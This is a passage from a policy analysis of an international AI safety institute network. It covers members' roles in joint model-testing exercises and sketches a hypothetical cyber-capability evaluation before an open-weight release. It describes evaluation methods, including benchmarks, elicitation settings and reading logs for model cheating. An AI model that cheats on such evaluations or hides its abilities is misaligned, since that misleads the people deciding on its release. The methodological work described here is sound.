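Singapore and the UK have recorded roles in all three exercises, and each of the others has a recorded role in two. One of the two US roles was some input on cybersecurity in February 2025, although the participant list for that exercise doesn't include the United States.

Members do not all get the same experience. Singapore and the UK ran models every time, while Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs. Canada is rich, so money alone does not explain the difference. A wealthy newcomer such as the UAE could also end up translating and grading while others run the tests. However, Canada may have chosen its role, and the table may understate what some institutes did if the reports describe the leaders' work more fully.

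Kenya's role grew during 2025. In February it graded answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis. By July it had written ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. Among the institutes not leading the exercise, only one other contributed new tasks. But Kenya's tasks ran on Singapore's platform and were scored under Singapore's framework. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues conclude that Kenya gained influence over the content of the tests but no documented means of rerunning them on its own.

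The paper calls this "extractive collaboration", which seems too harsh for the July exercise, since it also found that Kenya shared in the design. The paper concludes that independence depends on controlling the infrastructure, but acknowledges that this is partly true by definition, because it counts the ability to run tests as part of independence. Its advice is still useful to a government thinking of joining. It recommends that each participant lead at least one group of tasks, have direct access to the models, and be able to keep using the tools and data it helped build.

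Kenya's own accounts are mostly about hopes and status. At the launch, its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, told KBC that the network would help to "share knowledge" and avoid fragmented governance. Kenya News Agency quotes him as saying that the network aimed to create "a global platform for technical expertise". Both remarks date from before the network had done much. *Kenya must take lead in shaping the future of AI*, an opinion piece in Mwananchi, describes Kenya as "leading efforts to test AI models" within the network. The published reports do not support this, although Kenya may have done work that they do not cover.

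Other writers are more cautious about the technical benefit. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* counts Kenya's participation among "encouraging first steps", but argues that the country still needs the capacity to evaluate and independently test imported frontier systems. Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* focuses more on diplomacy and presents membership as a place at the world's "top table" for AI, which Kenya has whether or not it can run a model.

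Singapore's gains are mainly visible in the exercises. Its software, Moonshot, became the platform for the tests of safeguards and agents, and other institutes used its grading guides. Its staff could see what went wrong in one exercise and fix it in the next. Singapore is probably the most encouraging precedent for the UAE, another small, rich state with AI researchers. However, Singapore was in the group from Bletchley onwards and already had testing software to offer.

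The United States has been the most direct about what it wants. In February 2026 NIST said that the members' early consensus reflected many of the American institute's efforts, and that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". NIST has an obvious reason to emphasize American influence, but the July guidance does cite the American draft throughout. A member that brings a good draft can evidently shape what the others adopt.

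### Five possible losses

Membership can provide several things, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia lose access to almost no documents or tools by staying outside the network, because nearly all of them are public. The only disadvantage is an occasional wait for a full report.

Missing out on practical know-how is a moderate loss for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Members gain much of it by arguing about cases that the instructions did not foresee. In the multilingual exercise, discussions between the institutes led them to add a "not applicable" category for answers that graders could not sensibly mark. In the July exercise, graders disagreed about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some graders always chose a pass or a fail, while others were more willing to leave a case unmarked.

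The public reports record what the members decided, and sometimes why, but people who have worked through a grading dispute themselves are probably better at writing clear criteria the next time. The Abu Dhabi lab could get some of this practice by having two of its own teams grade the same answers separately. However, those teams would be less likely to notice assumptions they share, and this is where foreign colleagues help most. How much a new member would learn also depends on its role, because grading answers teaches people to write criteria but not to keep an agent running.

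The largest loss with good evidence behind it is probably a say in which risks and languages the members test. Vij and colleagues explain that the members wanted a mix of widely and less widely used languages, and that the institutes had native speakers of the ones they chose. Arabic was not among them, and the July exercise did not include it either. Kenya, a member, brought its language and the kinds of fraud it was concerned about into the testing.

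The network can test a language even if its home country is not a member. The July exercise included Hindi and Telugu, although India is not a member, and Canada's institute handled Farsi. Inclusion does not guarantee a good test, since the AI graders disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. But members know about that weakness because they tested those languages, and their exercises provide no equivalent finding for Arabic.

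The two states could fill this gap themselves. For the July exercise, members translated 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools into each language. The tools were harder to translate because a name changed in a task also has to change in every tool that uses it. Doing the same in Arabic would be manageable for the Abu Dhabi lab and MBZUAI, and the results would show how well a particular model's safeguards work in that language. The UAE would still have no vote on what the members test next, which matters more now that they are turning to guidance on agents.

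The UAE and Saudi Arabia have so far lost little recognition for their own test results by staying outside the network. It has not announced any system for members to accept one another's tests, so a Korean certificate has no advantage over one from Abu Dhabi in that respect. Members do get public credit. Kenyan staff, for example, are co-authors of the reports on both later exercises. An outside lab can earn some of the same trust by publishing its methods in enough detail for others to repeat its tests. If members adopted mutual recognition, the loss could grow quickly, because Gulf developers might have to pay for a second test to sell abroad.

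It is hardest to judge whether the UAE and Saudi Arabia miss early warnings by staying outside. Suppose one institute tests an unreleased model and finds it much better at cyberattacks than earlier ones. If that institute told the others, their governments could strengthen their defences before the release. In 2024, Adan and colleagues recommended sharing some test results, but they were not describing an existing practice of the network.

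The joint exercises were about methods and were not meant to provide such warnings, so they reveal little about what members tell each other in private. An urgent warning would probably go through intelligence channels first. If so, the UAE's relationship with Washington may matter more than membership in the network. Such warnings could be the most valuable of the five benefits if members do get them, but that has not been established.

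### A hypothetical test in Abu Dhabi

In a hypothetical case, an Emirati developer wants to publish the weights of a new model, and the government asks the Abu Dhabi lab to find out first whether the model could help with cyberattacks. The developer cooperates, so the lab has the full model. If SDAIA or another Saudi body set up a team in Riyadh, that team could follow the same steps.

The team starts with the decision the test will inform, which is whether to publish the weights. This rules out a test of how often the model refuses, since anyone with the weights could retrain it to comply. The team needs to know what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

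The team also has to choose between testing whether the model can complete security tasks by itself and testing how much it would help a person. These questions are easy to confuse, but the second requires a study with human participants and is outside the scope of the network's guidance. The team chooses the first because it can test that within a few weeks, and it notes in its report that the result will not cover help to a human attacker.

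The team can use the two benchmarks that members ran in July 2025, Cybench and Intercode, which are useful together because Intercode is easier. In that exercise, the models had solved barely 5% of Cybench after 150,000 tokens, while one of them had solved more than half of Intercode after 125,000. A newer model may solve nearly everything in both, and the team would then need harder tasks.

The puzzles have also been public for some time, so the answers may be in the model's training data. If the developer has released that data, as MBZUAI did with K2 Horizon, the team can search it for the answers, which is an advantage over testing a closed model. The team would not need to translate the puzzles into Arabic to estimate the model's full ability, since an attacker would use whichever language works best. A separate test in Arabic would make sense if the developer also planned to offer the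 model as a chatbot with safeguards.

Next comes elicitation. Following the network's rule of thumb, the team could divide the two benchmarks' 119 puzzles like this:

| Set | Cybench | Intercode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Tuning | 28 | 58 | 86 |
| Final test | 10 | 19 | 29 |

The team can start with the settings from the July exercise, which were a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each puzzle, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running commands and Python code. It should not simply copy them, because the models in that exercise stopped improving before 1 million tokens, and a newer one might keep improving for much longer.

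Testing a model only once on each puzzle could miss an ability that it has. On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did the same on 39. Seah and colleagues found that five attempts reduced the uncertainty in the average success rate about as much as ten did. But an attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once, so the team also counts how many puzzles the model solves at least once in ten attempts.

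Scoring is fairly simple because the model either finds the hidden text or does not, so the team can check the result automatically without an AI grader. The team still has to read the logs for broken puzzles and cheating. It can also look for other problems identified in the July exercise, including repetitive searching, invented information and badly formed commands. On puzzles it failed, one model in that exercise often gave up long before it ran out of tokens. With a model like that, the team would want to try instructions that encourage persistence before concluding that it lacks the ability. It should test those instructions only on the tuning puzzles, not the final ones.

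The score means little without a comparison, so the team also runs two or three well-known open models in exactly the same way. It checks its set-up by comparing its scores for those models with the scores other evaluators have published. The members' scores from July 2025 can't be used for this, because the public report does not name the models. For deciding whether to publish the new model, the most relevant comparison is with the best model people can already download. If the new model is no better, publishing it adds less risk.

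Suppose the model solves 18 of the 29 final puzzles at least once. That is 62%, but with so few puzzles, the true rate for similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 77%. Adding more puzzles would narrow this range much more than making extra attempts at the same 29.

Even a precise score would not settle the question. A practice puzzle has a known solution and usually nobody defending the system, so solving one is only indirect evidence about real attacks. The network's guidance explicitly does not cover how to interpret results, and governments have not agreed on a score at which a developer should keep a model's weights private. The team can tell the government how the model compares with others and how uncertain the result is, but someone in the government then has to decide how much risk to accept.

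The next table shows where the team could get what it needs at each step. The allies column is an inference about what an experienced institute could offer, because no such arrangement with either state is known.

| Step | Public | What an ally might supply | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Advice on defining the purpose and the ability to measure | An assessment of which attackers to worry about | An agreed level of ability that is too dangerous to release |
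| Benchmarks | Cybench, Intercode and American code for running Cybench | Unpublished puzzles | The lab's own supply of new puzzles |
| Elicitation | The three-way split and the settings from July 2025 | Techniques that worked on similar models | Certainty that a low score is the model's fault and not the team's |
| Scoring | Automatic checks and advice on reading logs | A second team to read the logs | Staff who have seen many such failures |
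| Comparison | Open models and other evaluators' scores | Results for closed or unreleased models | Names for the models in the July 2025 report |
| Interpretation | Methods for reporting uncertainty | Evidence from real attacks and studies with people | A rule for turning a score into a decision |

Membership would help most with elicitation and scoring. The lab could ask other institutes to check its set-up, and they might spot a fault its own staff had missed. It might also learn which models the members had tested. It probably would not get secret puzzles or results for unreleased models just by joining, and it would still have no agreed threshold, because the members have not published one either.

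For this test, a few weeks of help from one experienced institute would probably be more useful than membership in the network. The UK and Singapore are the obvious ones to ask, since they have run models in every joint exercise and publish the software the team would use.
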